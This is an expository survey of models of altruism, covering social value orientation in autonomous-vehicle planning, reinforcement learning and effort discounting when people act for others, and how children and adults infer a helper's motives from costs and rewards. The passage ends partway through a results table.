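*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) chose the angle φ by its effect on traffic. In its simulations, a vehicle tries to merge onto a highway where four connected self-driving cars travel among human-driven ones. The self-driving cars learned by trial and error, with a reward that combined their own progress, weighted by cos(φ), with the interests of other vehicles, weighted by sin(φ). The experimenters trained cars at many angles and looked for the one with the lowest average of the crash rate and the failed-merge rate. The best angle lay between pure selfishness and pure altruism. When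 all four self-driving cars used that angle and their reward included the interests of human drivers, 12.2% of merges failed. When only one of them behaved this way, 74.4% failed.

The experimenters built much of this striking contrast into the simulation. They designed the scene so that no car could make room on its own. They also gave altruistic cars a bonus for a successful merge that outweighed every other part of the reward, while a car at 0° received none of it. Because vehicles in the simulator can't stop on the ramp, a failed merge ends in a crash. The best angle in these simulations depends on how the designers scored progress and merging. Doubling the points for a merge would change it, so it is no guide to the best angle on a real road. The useful result is that a moderate angle can beat both extremes, even when judged by what is good for traffic as a whole.

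Later planners have applied the same formula to other tasks. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses it to make a car yield to pedestrians, and *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) uses it to make a car account for the driver behind. In *Learn2Drive* (2025), the angle is used to control the car's acceleration and can change with traffic conditions. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) studies a bottleneck where each vehicle weighs its own delay against its marginal social cost, the extra cost one more vehicle imposes on traffic as a whole. This makes "other's reward" more precise, because it counts everyone in the queue.

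These planners set the angle for one car, but a good setting also depends on the other party. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, collected 3,456 games in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, using keys to speed up or slow down. Players lost points for changing speed, gained 50 for crossing first, and received a heavy penalty for colliding. The researchers calculated each player's angle at each moment from the state of the game. In the smoothest crossings, the two angles quickly added up to about 90°. In collisions the sum stayed below 90°, and when both players held back it rose above 90°.

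When two players' angles add up to 90°, the cosine of each equals the sine of the other, so the utility formula puts the same weights on the same two rewards for both players, and they want the same outcome. A pedestrian at 70° and a driver at 20° both prefer the driver to go first. Two people at 45° also agree, but if they have equal amounts to gain, neither cares who goes first, and they may wave each other through. A car with a fixed, generous angle will have this problem with every polite pedestrian.

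Yang and colleagues then gave AI agents three principles drawn from the games: make the outcome predictable early, keep the two angles complementary, and respect whoever has the advantage of position or speed. In live games with people, an agent that followed all three earned nearly four times the total score of a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of humans. Simply telling language models to put safety first had reduced collisions but made them too cautious about crossing. People played these games on keyboards with no one at risk, and they may well be more careful with a real car.

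### Whether a courteous car gets exploited

If drivers learn that self-driving cars give way, they may start cutting in front of them. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (Buckman, Karaman and Rus, 2023) provides some support for this worry. In its highway simulations, drivers knew one another's angles. Raising the share of prosocial drivers made little difference to overall flow, and the benefits went disproportionately to egoistic and fast drivers. The 2021 merging simulations were more encouraging, since both human-driven and self-driving vehicles travelled farther when the self-driving cars were considerate. But the simulated humans in the merging study followed fixed rules and couldn't learn to take advantage of considerate cars, so those results don't show whether real drivers would.

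Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's angle need not stay fixed. The car could become more competitive during merges, for example, or the user could set the angle. But the car's "own reward" is mostly its passenger's time, so passengers who can set the angle have a reason to choose a low one for their own car, even if they would like every other car to have a high one.

A high angle also doesn't require a car to give way to everyone. At 45°, it gives up 2 seconds only if the other driver saves more than 2, so it wouldn't do so for a driver who would save half a second by pushing in. But an aggressive driver can change the calculation by accelerating into the gap, so that the car risks a collision if it doesn't yield. Even a car at 0° should then brake, because a crash would be bad for its own passenger too. Lowering the car's angle would therefore protect it from drivers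 who exploit its willingness to give up time, but it would still have to brake for drivers who force their way in.

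## Learning and working for another person's reward

In the dictator game and the slider task, the chooser sees exactly what each option gives the other person, and generosity costs only money. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn by trial and error what helps someone, and helping takes effort. Psychologists have mostly studied learning and effort separately. In some experiments, people learn which symbol earns money for themselves, for another person or for nobody. In others, they decide whether a reward is worth the physical effort of earning it.

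### Learning what pays for someone else

Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, ran the first kind of experiment in a brain scanner. Participants chose between symbols and had to learn from the outcomes which ones tended to pay. The standard model of this is reinforcement learning, in which each outcome shifts what the person expects from a symbol:

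new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the outcome minus the old value. Suppose a symbol starts with a value of 0 and earns 1 point. With a learning rate of 0.3, its value rises to 0.3. A second win produces a prediction error of 0.7 and raises the value to 0.51. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same two wins raise it only to 0.19.

With a separate learning rate for each recipient, one person can have a rate of 0.3 when playing for themselves and 0.1 when playing for a stranger. The softmax rule turns the learned values into choices. Suppose one symbol has won twice, the other still has a value of 0, and the inverse temperature is 5. This person then picks the winning symbol again 93% of the time for themselves but only 72% of the time for the stranger. The difference arises because they learned less from the stranger's two wins, not because they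 are holding back, since earning a point for the stranger does not require them to give anything up.

Lockwood and colleagues found that people can learn to benefit others, though more slowly than they learn to benefit themselves, and that more empathic people learned faster for others. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* (Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues, 2021) then compared 75 people aged 18 to 36 with 77 aged 60 to 80. Each participant waved a gloved hand at a stranger on the other side of a door, then made 48 choices for each recipient. The task suits a comparison of age groups because participants never choose between money for themselves and money for someone else. Older people tend to be wealthier, so if they give more in a dictator game, it may only be because they miss the money less.

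Of the four models that Cutler and colleagues compared, the best had three learning rates, one for each recipient, and a single temperature. Young adults learned faster for themselves than for the stranger, and no faster for the stranger than for nobody. Older adults learned more slowly than young adults for themselves, but about as fast for the stranger. They also learned faster for the stranger than for nobody. Cutler and colleagues conclude that learning to help others is preserved in old age. The data were about four times as probable if the two age groups learn equally fast for a stranger as if they don't, which is moderate evidence that they do. It is much less clear whether older adults learn equally fast for themselves and for others, because the data were almost equally probable either way.

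The older adults' learning rate was preserved, but they still made worse choices. They picked the better symbol 64% of the time, compared with 80% for young adults, and the gap was not reliably smaller when the stranger benefited. Their choices followed the learned values less closely (a median temperature of 0.19, against 0.05), so a stranger would probably have earned more from a young partner. Because the study compared two groups at one point in time, it can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

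Cutler and colleagues suspect that older people are more motivated to help. In their sample, older adults reported less callousness than young adults, and the less callous older adults tended to learn faster for the stranger (r = −0.33). Among young adults, the correlation was positive but not significant (r = 0.21), so the learning rate can't be a simple measure of concern for others.

### When a slower learner does better

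Westhoff, Blankenstein and colleagues gave a similar task to 74 people aged 9 to 21 (*Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). One picture had a 75% chance of winning a point and the other had a 25% chance; a choice that didn't win lost a point. Older participants made better choices whoever they played for, but the improvement with age was largest when they played for another person. Participants learned about equally well for themselves and for others only from mid-adolescence onward.

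Better performance went with lower learning rates, the reverse of what Cutler and colleagues found. The way a learning rate affects choices explains both results. The good picture in Westhoff and colleagues' task was worth 0.5 points on average and the bad one −0.5. Suppose a participant has learned both values correctly, and the good picture then loses a point. The prediction error is −1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the good picture's value falls to 0.35, and it still looks better than the bad one. With a rate of 0.8, its value falls to −0.7, which is below the bad picture's −0.5, so the participant will probably switch to the bad picture after one unlucky outcome.

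The best learning rate therefore lies between ignoring new outcomes and overreacting to them, and it depends on the task. Cutler and colleagues simulated 10,000 learners on their task and found that the best rate was about 0.55. Every rate they estimated from a real participant was lower, so for their participants a higher rate was better. Westhoff and colleagues suggest that their results differed because their task included losses and because their model allowed a wide range of inverse temperatures, which can affect the estimated learning rates. In their adolescent sample, a low learning rate did not indicate indifference to others. More empathic participants performed better for others and had lower learning rates, although the link between empathy and learning rates weakened when they controlled for age (p = 0.06).

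The update rule also leaves out some of what people can learn, because it changes only the value of the option they chose. Psychologists call learning of this kind model-free. In model-based learning, people also use what they know about how the task works. In *Prosocial learning*, Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues (2023) tested whether people rely on the two kinds differently when someone else benefits. Players chose between spaceships 1 and 2 on some trials and between 3 and 4 on others. Ships 1 and 3 always flew to one planet, ships 2 and 4 to another, and the profit depended on the planet. Suppose a player makes a large profit with ship 1 and must next choose between ships 3 and 4. A purely model-free learner has learned nothing about either ship from that profit, while a model-based learner picks ship 3 because it goes to the same planet as ship 1.

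Thirty-six people played some rounds for themselves and some for a stranger who sat about a metre away and rated their performance. Their average score for model-based learning was 0.360 when playing for themselves and 0.364 when playing for the stranger. Model-free learning differed (p = 0.01), but Navidi and colleagues set that difference aside because players relied less on model-free learning. This is weak evidence that people learn in the same way for others as for themselves. The stranger watched both kinds of round, which may have made players try equally hard in each. The experimenter also named the beneficiary only at the start of each block, so players may have lost track of whom they were playing for.

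### Not noticing and not minding

In these experiments, each choice benefits at most one party, so they don't measure how people trade one person's reward against another's. In *Differential Reward Learning for Self and Others Predicts Self-Reported Altruism*, Kwak, Pearson and Huettel (2014) made each choice affect both parties. Their 102 participants each drew 100 cards from four decks, and every card won or lost money both for the player and for a charity that helps severely ill children. One deck was good for both, one was bad for both, one was good for the player but bad for the charity, and one was the reverse.

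The model keeps two running values for each deck, one for the player's money and one for the charity's, each with its own learning rate. It then takes a weighted average of the two. The parameter w is the charity's weight divided by the player's, so if a player puts 80% of the weight on their own money and 20% on the charity's, w is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The charity's learning rate determines how quickly players discover that a deck is losing the charity's money, and w determines how much that discovery affects their choices.

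Players who put relatively more weight on the charity also described themselves as more altruistic (r = 0.29). The learning rates were harder to interpret. Seven players learned which decks were good for the charity but not which were good for themselves, yet their learning rates were higher for their own money than for the charity's. Kwak and colleagues explain this in the same way as the adolescents' results: a high rate makes values fluctuate, while a low one lets them settle. But the estimates may also be poor, because someone who gives the charity's money almost no weight will make much the same choices however fast they learn about it.

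The same problem affects simpler measures. A player who keeps drawing from a deck that loses the charity's money may not have noticed the losses or may not mind them, and Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out indifference. Most of the successful players' choices also provide little information about w. The 36 who learned about both kinds of reward drew an average of 69 times out of 100 from the deck that was good for both, which suits anyone with a positive w.

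### Deciding whether the work is worth it

In the effort experiments, participants know what the work will earn and only have to decide whether to do it. Modellers describe the decision with effort discounting, the fall in a reward's value as the effort needed to get it rises:

value = reward − K × effort²

Effort can be measured as a percentage of the hardest the person can squeeze a handle, and K sets how steeply the value falls as effort rises. Because effort is squared, going from 70% to 80% of one's maximum lowers the value five times as much as going from 10% to 20%.

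Suppose a hard option gives a reward of 10 for an effort of 0.8, and an effortless option gives 5. If a person's K is 5 when they work for themselves, the hard option is worth 10 − 5 × 0.8² = 6.8, so they choose it. If their K is 9 when they work for someone else, the hard option is worth 10 − 9 × 0.8² = 4.24, so they choose the effortless one and the other person gets 5 instead of 10. If the effort were 0.5, the hard option would be worth 8.75 when they work for themselves and 7.75 when they work for the other person, so they would choose it in both cases.

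People do behave like this when the reward is money. *Prosocial apathy for helping others when effort is required* (2017) reports that people were less willing to choose highly effortful acts for others than for themselves, and used less force when they did choose to work for someone else. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports the same reluctance in a task that involved clicking boxes on a screen in a given order, and the reluctance again grew with the amount of work.

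A higher K for others can arise in two ways. The work itself may feel worse when someone else benefits, or the work may feel the same and the other person's reward may count for less. In the second case, the utility of working for the other person is

w × reward − K_self × effort²

Dividing by w doesn't change which option is better, and it gives reward − (K_self/w) × effort². So a person who gives the other's reward a weight of w looks like someone whose K for others is K_self/w. In the example, Ks of 5 and 9 would correspond to a w of 5/9, or about 0.56.

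The two accounts make different predictions about the effect of larger rewards. If only the cost of effort depends on the recipient, an extra unit of reward should motivate people equally whether it goes to them or to a stranger, but if the weight differs, it should motivate them less when it goes to a stranger. Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, had 40 students choose between a small payment for no effort and a larger one for rapidly pressing a button with the little finger. The students discounted rewards more steeply when the stranger would get the money, and larger rewards also increased their willingness to work by less, which suggests a lower weight. But they also disliked the work more when it benefited the stranger, and this difference grew as the work got harder, although they didn't find the work more difficult when it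 was for the stranger. The cost and the weight may both change with the recipient, in which case K_self/K_other doesn't measure w alone.

### Earning money and preventing pain

In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the money with electric shocks. Their 50 participants could accept six painful shocks, or squeeze a handle at 40% to 80% of their maximum force to reduce the number to between one and five. Half of the choices concerned their own shocks and half those of a supposed other participant, who was a confederate and never received a shock. Six people doubted that the other person existed, but leaving them out didn't change the main results.

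Participants chose to work on 67% of trials for themselves and 71% for the other person. They squeezed about equally hard for both and took an average of 1.23 seconds to decide in both cases. The discounting formula fitted these choices too, with shocks as a negative reward and the five effort levels numbered 1 to 5. The average K was 0.19 for oneself and 0.17 for the other person. For someone with these values, working at effort level 4 to cut six shocks to two is worth −2 − 0.19 × 16 = −5.04 when the shocks are their own and −4.72 when they are the other person's. Doing nothing is worth −6, so they work in both cases. These Ks are much smaller than those in the earlier example only because effort here runs from 1 to 5.

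If the work feels equally bad whoever benefits, the two averages imply a w of about 1.1, far above the 0.11 that Stanley and colleagues found with money. The evidence that the two Ks are equal is weak, because the data are only about twice as probable if the Ks are equal as if they differ. The evidence from choices and force is stronger, at a little over four to one in each case.

Earlier studies of pain had similar results. Massaccesi and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up more money to spare a stranger shocks than to spare themselves, and one by Lengersdorff and colleagues in which people learned to avoid shocks better for a stranger than for themselves. In the University of Oxford's *Helping others can be too much effort*, Matthew Apps, the senior author of the 2017 effort study, described people as very prosocial about physical harm, less so about giving up money, and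 often apathetic about effort. The shock experiment suggests that this apathy may have come more from the money at stake than from the effort.

Several explanations are possible, and Massaccesi and colleagues' data count against some of them. People are also reluctant to work to save a stranger from losing money, so the explanation can't simply be that preventing something bad motivates people more than gaining something good. Participants rated the stranger's shocks as less unpleasant than their own, so they didn't believe that the stranger suffered more. People may feel more empathy for pain than for a missed payment. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire didn't work any harder for the other person, but a general questionnaire may be too crude to settle this. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a placebo painkiller made people less willing to work to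 spare others pain, and lower empathy accounted for the change.

Moral obligation seems the most promising explanation. Most people think it is wrong to let someone be hurt when they could easily prevent it, but few think they owe a stranger a bonus payment. People may also be more cautious when they don't know how badly an outcome will affect someone else, and misjudging this is more serious when the outcome is pain than when it is a small sum of money. Massaccesi and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their experiment tested neither directly.

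The difference could also come from how much people want things for themselves. Many participants in the money studies were students who had come for the payment, and they may care more about their own earnings than about avoiding a few shocks. Suppose someone values a pound for a stranger and sparing the stranger a shock at 4 each. If they value a pound for themselves at 8 and avoiding a shock to themselves at 4, their w is 0.5 for money and 1 for pain, although they value the two benefits to the stranger equally. To test this, researchers would need to test the same people with money and shocks of matched value, which Massaccesi and colleagues did not do.

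### After the work is done

People often value a reward more when they have worked for it, and Zheng and Tang tested whether this also happens when the reward goes to someone else. Before the choice task described above, the same 40 students had to press the button at between 10% and 90% of their maximum rate. If they succeeded, they or a stranger had a 50% chance of receiving up to 1 yuan. About a third of a second after the student saw the result, the experimenters recorded the reward positivity, an electrical brain response that is larger when an outcome is more rewarding.

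When large sums were for the stranger, the response was smaller after more effort (p = 0.004). When they were for the student, the response tended to be larger after more effort, but this increase fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The evidence is stronger for the difference between these two patterns than for the increase when the student benefited. With small sums, effort made no difference for either recipient.

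Zheng and Tang interpret this to mean that effort makes people value their own rewards more and other people's less. That is a lot to infer from a brain signal, since the students never said how much they valued a reward after earning it. The students also pressed more slowly when working for the stranger. Zheng and Tang adjusted for this but accept that weaker motivation could still explain part of the result. The drop was clearest in students who were relatively willing to work. Zheng and Tang suggest that these students noticed the unfairness of working hard while someone else got the money. If so, the formula with a fixed K would miss a drawback of effort that appears only after the work is done. This drawback might make people less willing to help the next time, though the experiment didn't test that.

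### Whether the measures agree within a person

The learning rate, K and w measure different things about the same helper. Someone may be slow to notice that a neighbour likes having the bins brought in, care a great deal once they know, and still find the work tiring. A single failure to help could come from slow learning, lack of concern or the effort involved, and each would need a different remedy: a clearer sign of what the neighbour wants, a stronger reason to help, or easier work.

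The best evidence that people behave consistently for themselves and for others concerns K. Among 38 of Zheng and Tang's students, those who discounted rewards steeply for themselves also tended to do so for the stranger (r = 0.52). Someone who won't work for others may therefore dislike work in general, so judging how they treat other people requires looking at the difference between their two Ks. None of these experiments estimated a learning rate, K and w for the same participants. Kwak and colleagues came closest, estimating a weight and two learning rates for each player. The weight predicted self-reported altruism, but overall rates of learning did not.

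Questionnaires provide indirect evidence. In the shock experiment, people with more positive attitudes to helping discounted the other person's pain relief less steeply (a correlation of magnitude 0.36). In Cutler and colleagues' study, less callous older adults learned faster when the rewards went to a stranger. So both K and the learning rate are related to how much people say they care, at least in some groups. But two measures can each have a correlation of about a third with such scores and still be unrelated to each other, so a person's learning rate can't yet be used in place of their K, nor can either be used in place of w.

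## Judging willingness to help from what help costs

When someone doesn't help, an onlooker often can't tell whether that person cared too little or would have found helping too hard. According to Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, observers tell the difference by using what they know about the reward of an action to work out its cost, or the reverse. This is part of the naive utility calculus, in which people explain one another's actions as reward weighed against cost.

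### From plans to motives

A plan is a series of actions that leads to some final state of the world. Its utility is the reward of that state minus the cost of every action on the way:

U(plan) = R(final state) − sum of C(actions)

Suppose a tin on a high shelf is worth 5 to a shopper, the walk to the shelf costs her 1 and the climb costs 3. Fetching the tin then has a utility of 1. Choices follow the softmax rule, so the probability of a plan is proportional to exp(U/κ), where κ, equal to 1/β, sets the amount of noise. An observer reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

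P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

In the dropped-shopping example, the bystander knew the cost of stopping and had to infer only the altruistic weight, w. Here the observer may also be unsure of the cost.

A helper's reward can include another person's utility, so the utility of helping is

U(help) = own reward + w × gain in other's utility − cost

The other person's utility is their reward minus their cost, so sparing them effort helps them. The shopper gets her tin either way, but her utility rises from 1 to 5 if a passer-by hands it to her. For a passer-by with w = 0.3 and a cost of 1, helping has a utility of 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2. A taller shopper, who doesn't need to climb, would gain only 1, so helping her would have a utility of 0.3 × 1 − 1 = −0.7.

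### What a refusal reveals

R now stands for everything a person would get out of helping, including w times the other's gain. Suppose the observer knows the cost and thinks every value of R from 0 to 10 is equally likely, which gives an average of 5. Without noise, a person helps whenever R is greater than the cost. If someone refuses to help at a cost of 1, the observer can infer that their R is below 1, with an average of 0.5.

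| Cost of helping | Average R after a refusal | Average R after help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

Observers think much less of someone who refuses to help when helping would be easy, but their opinion hardly changes when helping would be very demanding. When someone does help, more demanding help is stronger evidence of willingness, so giving up a weekend to help someone move house shows much more than handing them a pen.

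The inference also depends on how much the other person stands to gain. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the helper gets nothing else out of helping, refusing to give up 1 so that the other person gains 10 implies an average w of 0.05. If the other person would gain only 2, the same refusal implies an average of 0.25.

Noise makes observers more forgiving, because even a caring person sometimes fails to do something easy. With κ = 1, the average R after a refusal rises from 0.5 to about 1.4 when the cost is 1, but only from 2.5 to 2.8 when the cost is 5, so a refusal still looks worse when the cost is low.

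Uncertainty about the cost matters more. Suppose the observer thinks helping would cost this person either 1 or 9, with equal chance. A refusal is nine times as likely if the cost is 9, so the observer becomes 90% sure that helping was hard, and the average R falls only from 5 to 4.1. A payment similarly weakens the evidence from helping. If someone helps at a cost of 5 but expects to receive 4 for it, their average R, not counting the payment, is 5.5 instead of 7.5. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people especially admire helpers who don't know a reward is coming, but they say this is untested.

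### Puppets that climb and puppets that refuse

In *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014) tested whether five- and six-year-olds reason like this about ordinary choices. In one experiment, a puppet chose a banana over a watermelon slice when both were on a short box, but took the watermelon when the banana was on a tall box that tired him out. Although he had chosen each fruit once, 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana more. In a control condition, where neither fruit required climbing, 7 of 16 picked the corresponding fruit.

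Another experiment asked children to infer a cost. Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, while Grover liked both equally. With a cookie on a tall box and a cracker on a short one, both puppets took the cracker. Suppose Cookie Monster values a cookie at 8 and a cracker at 4, and climbing the short box costs him 1. The cracker is then worth 3 to him after the climb, so he would go for the cookie unless climbing the tall box cost him at least 5. Grover's choice is almost no evidence of how hard climbing is for him, since he had no reason to climb higher for a treat he liked no better. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. In a version with clovers and daisies, where only Grover had a preference, 13 of 16 chose Grover.

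Children could also set up informative tests. When asked to arrange two treats to find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 put its favourite on the tall box. In another experiment the treats were already in place, and 12 of 16 sent in the puppet whose favourite was on the tall box. These choices were informative because a puppet whose favourite is on the short box will take it whether or not it can climb. An adult can use the same logic to find out whether a friend is unwilling to help or just busy, by asking for a favour that takes very little time.

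The groups were small. Guessing would produce 12 or more predicted answers out of 16 about 4% of the time, and the difference between 12 and 7 in Ernie's experiment isn't statistically reliable (p = 0.15 by Fisher's exact test). But across all the tests, 63 of 80 answers matched the predictions, which would be very unlikely if children were guessing.

*Not So Innocent* (Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2015) applied the idea to refusals. Two-year-olds saw one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. They preferred to play with the more competent puppet and judged it to be nicer. After both puppets refused to help a parent work the toy, the children still wanted to play with the more competent puppet, but now judged the less competent one to be nicer. If helping had a cost of 1 for the more competent puppet and 5 for the other, the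 table gives average rewards of 0.5 and 2.5, so the less competent puppet probably wanted to help more.

The reversal between the two questions shows that children weren't just calling the puppet they liked best "nice". *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo and Spelke, 2022) points out that young children often weigh outcomes above intentions when adults ask them to judge people, but a difference in outcomes can't explain the children's answers here, because neither puppet helped.

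Children could give the same answers by applying a moral rule, without estimating anyone's motives. Ting and Baillargeon (2021), in *Toddlers draw broad negative inferences from wrongdoers' moral violations*, argue that two-year-olds already expect people to follow certain principles and think badly of those who break them. A child who believes that people should help when they easily can would blame the competent puppet, however much either puppet wanted to help. Experimenters could separate the two accounts by using more than two levels of difficulty. If children use a simple rule, their blame should drop once, when helping stops being easy, whereas if they use the calculus, it should fall gradually as helping gets harder.

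In most of these tasks, children already knew something about either the cost or the reward and inferred the other. In a test of the full model, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues asked adults to infer both from an agent's route. In one example, the agent crossed a map with two kinds of terrain and could collect either of two packages on the way. A detour for a package suggests that the agent values it, but to judge how much, the observer also has to infer from the route how hard the ground is to cross. The model matched people's judgements better than one that inferred only the agent's goal.

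### What infants might be tracking

Part of this reasoning appears before children can talk. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants a character that would jump a low barrier to reach a yellow figure, but not a medium one. To reach a blue figure, it would jump the medium barrier, but not a high one. With the barriers gone, infants looked longer when the character chose yellow, which suggests they had expected it to choose blue.

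Infants might have been tracking something simpler than effort, such as how far or how long the character moved. Liu's dissertation, *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (2020), reports the same result with steeper slopes and with wider gaps. No single feature of the movement, such as its speed, duration or length, explained the results of all three experiments. Models that treated cost as distance, or reward as the number of times the character had chosen a goal, each failed to explain some of the findings, as did a model that kept cost and reward separate. These failures are good evidence against each of those models, but infants might use a mixture of simple rules that none of them captures.

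These infants were judging what a character wanted for itself. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how toddlers judge helpers. In its animations, two red circles each tried to push a boulder uphill, one on a steep hill and the other on a shallow one. One helper always pushed the circle on the steep hill, and another always pushed the one on the shallow hill. Of 20 toddlers aged about 16 months, 15 reached for the helper from the steep hill. In a second experiment, toddlers looked longer at that helper, but they showed no such preference when the same figures pushed boulders without helping anyone, so they don't simply like whoever does the harder job.

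By the formula above, sparing someone a hard climb benefits them more than sparing them an easy one. But pushing someone up a steep hill takes more effort, so toddlers might have inferred from the effort that the helper cared more. A third experiment makes this explanation less likely. The hills and boulders were identical, but toddlers had seen that one circle was weaker than the other. They looked at the weaker circle's helper for 14.2 seconds on average and at the stronger circle's helper for 10.5. Woo and colleagues suggest that toddlers may compare the total benefit to both circles, or may simply decide that one needs help and the other doesn't.

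Woo and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments failed to find that infants prefer helpers to hinderers, although a meta-analysis found this preference overall. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, suggests that infants in some earlier experiments may have preferred whoever was more socially engaged, whether or not that character furthered anyone's goal. Such a preference wouldn't easily explain a choice between two characters who both push someone uphill. The samples are also small. Woo and colleagues tested groups of 20 to 32 toddlers and describe their sample sizes as similar to those in the study of refusing puppets, so the finding that toddlers excuse an incompetent refuser needs replication in larger groups.

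### Considerate acts that cost nothing

A choice can show concern for others without being a sacrifice. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, asked adults to judge people who were choosing snacks. Suppose Mia, who prefers brownies, takes two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, and Sam gets the rest. When Mia doesn't know what Sam likes, people think she is considerate if she takes one of each and selfish if she takes both brownies. When she knows that Sam prefers cupcakes, the judgement reverses. Taking both brownies now gives each of them the treats they like, and people infer that she cares about Sam as well as herself.

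Mia would take both brownies even if she were selfish, so taking them is only weak evidence that she cares about Sam. It is still some evidence, because she has more reason to take them if she also values Sam's reward. Taking one of each is stronger evidence that she doesn't care, since Sam would rather have had the cupcakes.

The model can explain why leaving a choice seems considerate only if a second treat of the same kind is worth less than the first. Suppose Sam values his favourite at 8 and the other treat at 4, and a second treat of the same kind is worth half as much as the first. If Mia doesn't know his favourite, leaving two treats of one kind gives him either 12 or 6, an average of 9. Leaving one of each always gives him 12. If second treats kept their full value, both options would average 12, and an observer could learn nothing from her choice about her concern for him.

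Two experiments with 40 adults each supported the model. Participants rated how much people like Mia cared about themselves and about the other person, and the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.89 in the first experiment and 0.87 in the second. In the second, a model that used only the chooser's sacrifice correlated at 0.58, and one that used only what the other person received correlated at 0.01. These correlations describe averages over participants. Because Davis and colleagues standardised the ratings, the correlations measure how well the model predicts which choices look more caring, not how well it predicts the size of the w people infer.

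In another experiment, participants already knew how much the chooser cared about the other person, and inferred from the choice what the chooser knew. If a considerate colleague takes the last scone, people may conclude that the colleague thinks nobody else wants it. A good reputation can therefore protect someone from blame, because observers attribute the apparent slight to a mistaken belief.

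### When observers misread a refusal

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues concede that people may be too quick to treat a failure to help as a lack of concern. Someone may have wanted to help but planned badly. Observers may also assume that other people have the same costs as they do. An observer who thinks a favour costs 1 when it really costs 5 will infer an average reward of 0.5 from a refusal, instead of 2.5. A colleague with a bad back who won't lift a box can look uncaring to anyone who doesn't know about the injury.

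Helpers misjudge costs too. A neighbour may agree to help with a move, discover how much furniture there is and back out. People act on the costs and rewards they expect, so backing out doesn't show that the neighbour never cared. Four-year-olds have some grasp of this. When two puppets chose the same unfamiliar fruit and one then said "yuck", the children could tell which puppet had never tried it.

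An action that looks costly can be enjoyable in itself. *Crazy for you! Understanding Utility in Joint Actions* reports that adults preferred to do a task with a partner even though coordinating lowered their individual utility. If someone helps carry a sofa because they enjoy the company, an observer who counts only the effort will overestimate their w. The theory allows actions to be rewarding in themselves, but Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think people consider this only when they can't explain the action as a costly means to a rewarding outcome.

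They also leave out cultural norms. An observer could treat breaking a norm as one more cost, but only if they know the norm. For example, where guests aren't supposed to clear the table, a guest who stays seated may be eager to help, but an observer who doesn't know the custom will think the guest is lazy.

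## Recognising help, and helping when the goal is unclear

Observers have to recognise an action as a favour before they can judge what it reveals about the person who did it. In most of the experiments on cost, observers already knew what everyone wanted. But someone who sees one person push another's stalled car may have to work out both where the driver is trying to go and whether the push helps. Helpers face much the same problem, because they often have to act before they are sure of the goal. Researchers model both situations with inverse planning, which infers an agent's goal by finding the one that would make its actions sensible.

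### A model of helping and hindering

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied inverse planning to animations of two agents, Small and Large, in a maze. The maze contained a flower, a tree and, in half of the scenarios, a boulder. Small always wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, but about 40% of its attempted moves failed. Large never failed, and it could push both the boulder and Small. Large might want to reach the flower or the tree itself, or to help or hinder Small.

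When Large has a social goal, its reward for an action is

reward = w × Small's expected reward − cost of own action

The altruistic weight, w, is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Small's expected reward depends on what Large thinks Small wants and will do next. Suppose a push would raise Small's expected reward by 0.5 and subtract 1 from Large's reward. If staying put subtracts nothing, Large does better by pushing only if w is above 2. In the model that Ullman and colleagues tested, staying put subtracted 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 1.8. These weights aren't comparable with the 0.11 from money games, because the units of reward in the maze are arbitrary.

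The formula defines help by its effect on the other agent, not by any particular movement. Large can help by pushing Small towards the flower, by clearing the boulder out of its path or by moving aside. The same push hinders Small if Small wants the tree.

The model infers Large's goal with Bayes' rule. Small's goal is also unknown, so the inference covers every combination of the two agents' goals. In one scenario, Large wanders over both the flower and the tree, then steps into Small's path. Suppose an observer thinks all four of Large's goals are equally likely before that step. Suppose also that a hinderer values blocking Small 1 more than staying put, an agent that wants the flower or the tree values it 1 less, and a helper values it 2 less. With an inverse temperature of 2, the softmax rule gives a hinderer an 88% chance of blocking, an agent that wants either object a 12% chance, and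 a helper a 2% chance. After seeing the block, the observer should be about 77% sure that Large is hindering.

Twenty adults watched 96 clips, made by cutting off each of 24 scenarios at four points. After each clip, they chose the most likely goal for each agent. Ullman and colleagues compared the judgements about Large with the predictions of their model and of an alternative model that used ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved and how close it was to Small. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and the average human judgements.

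| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
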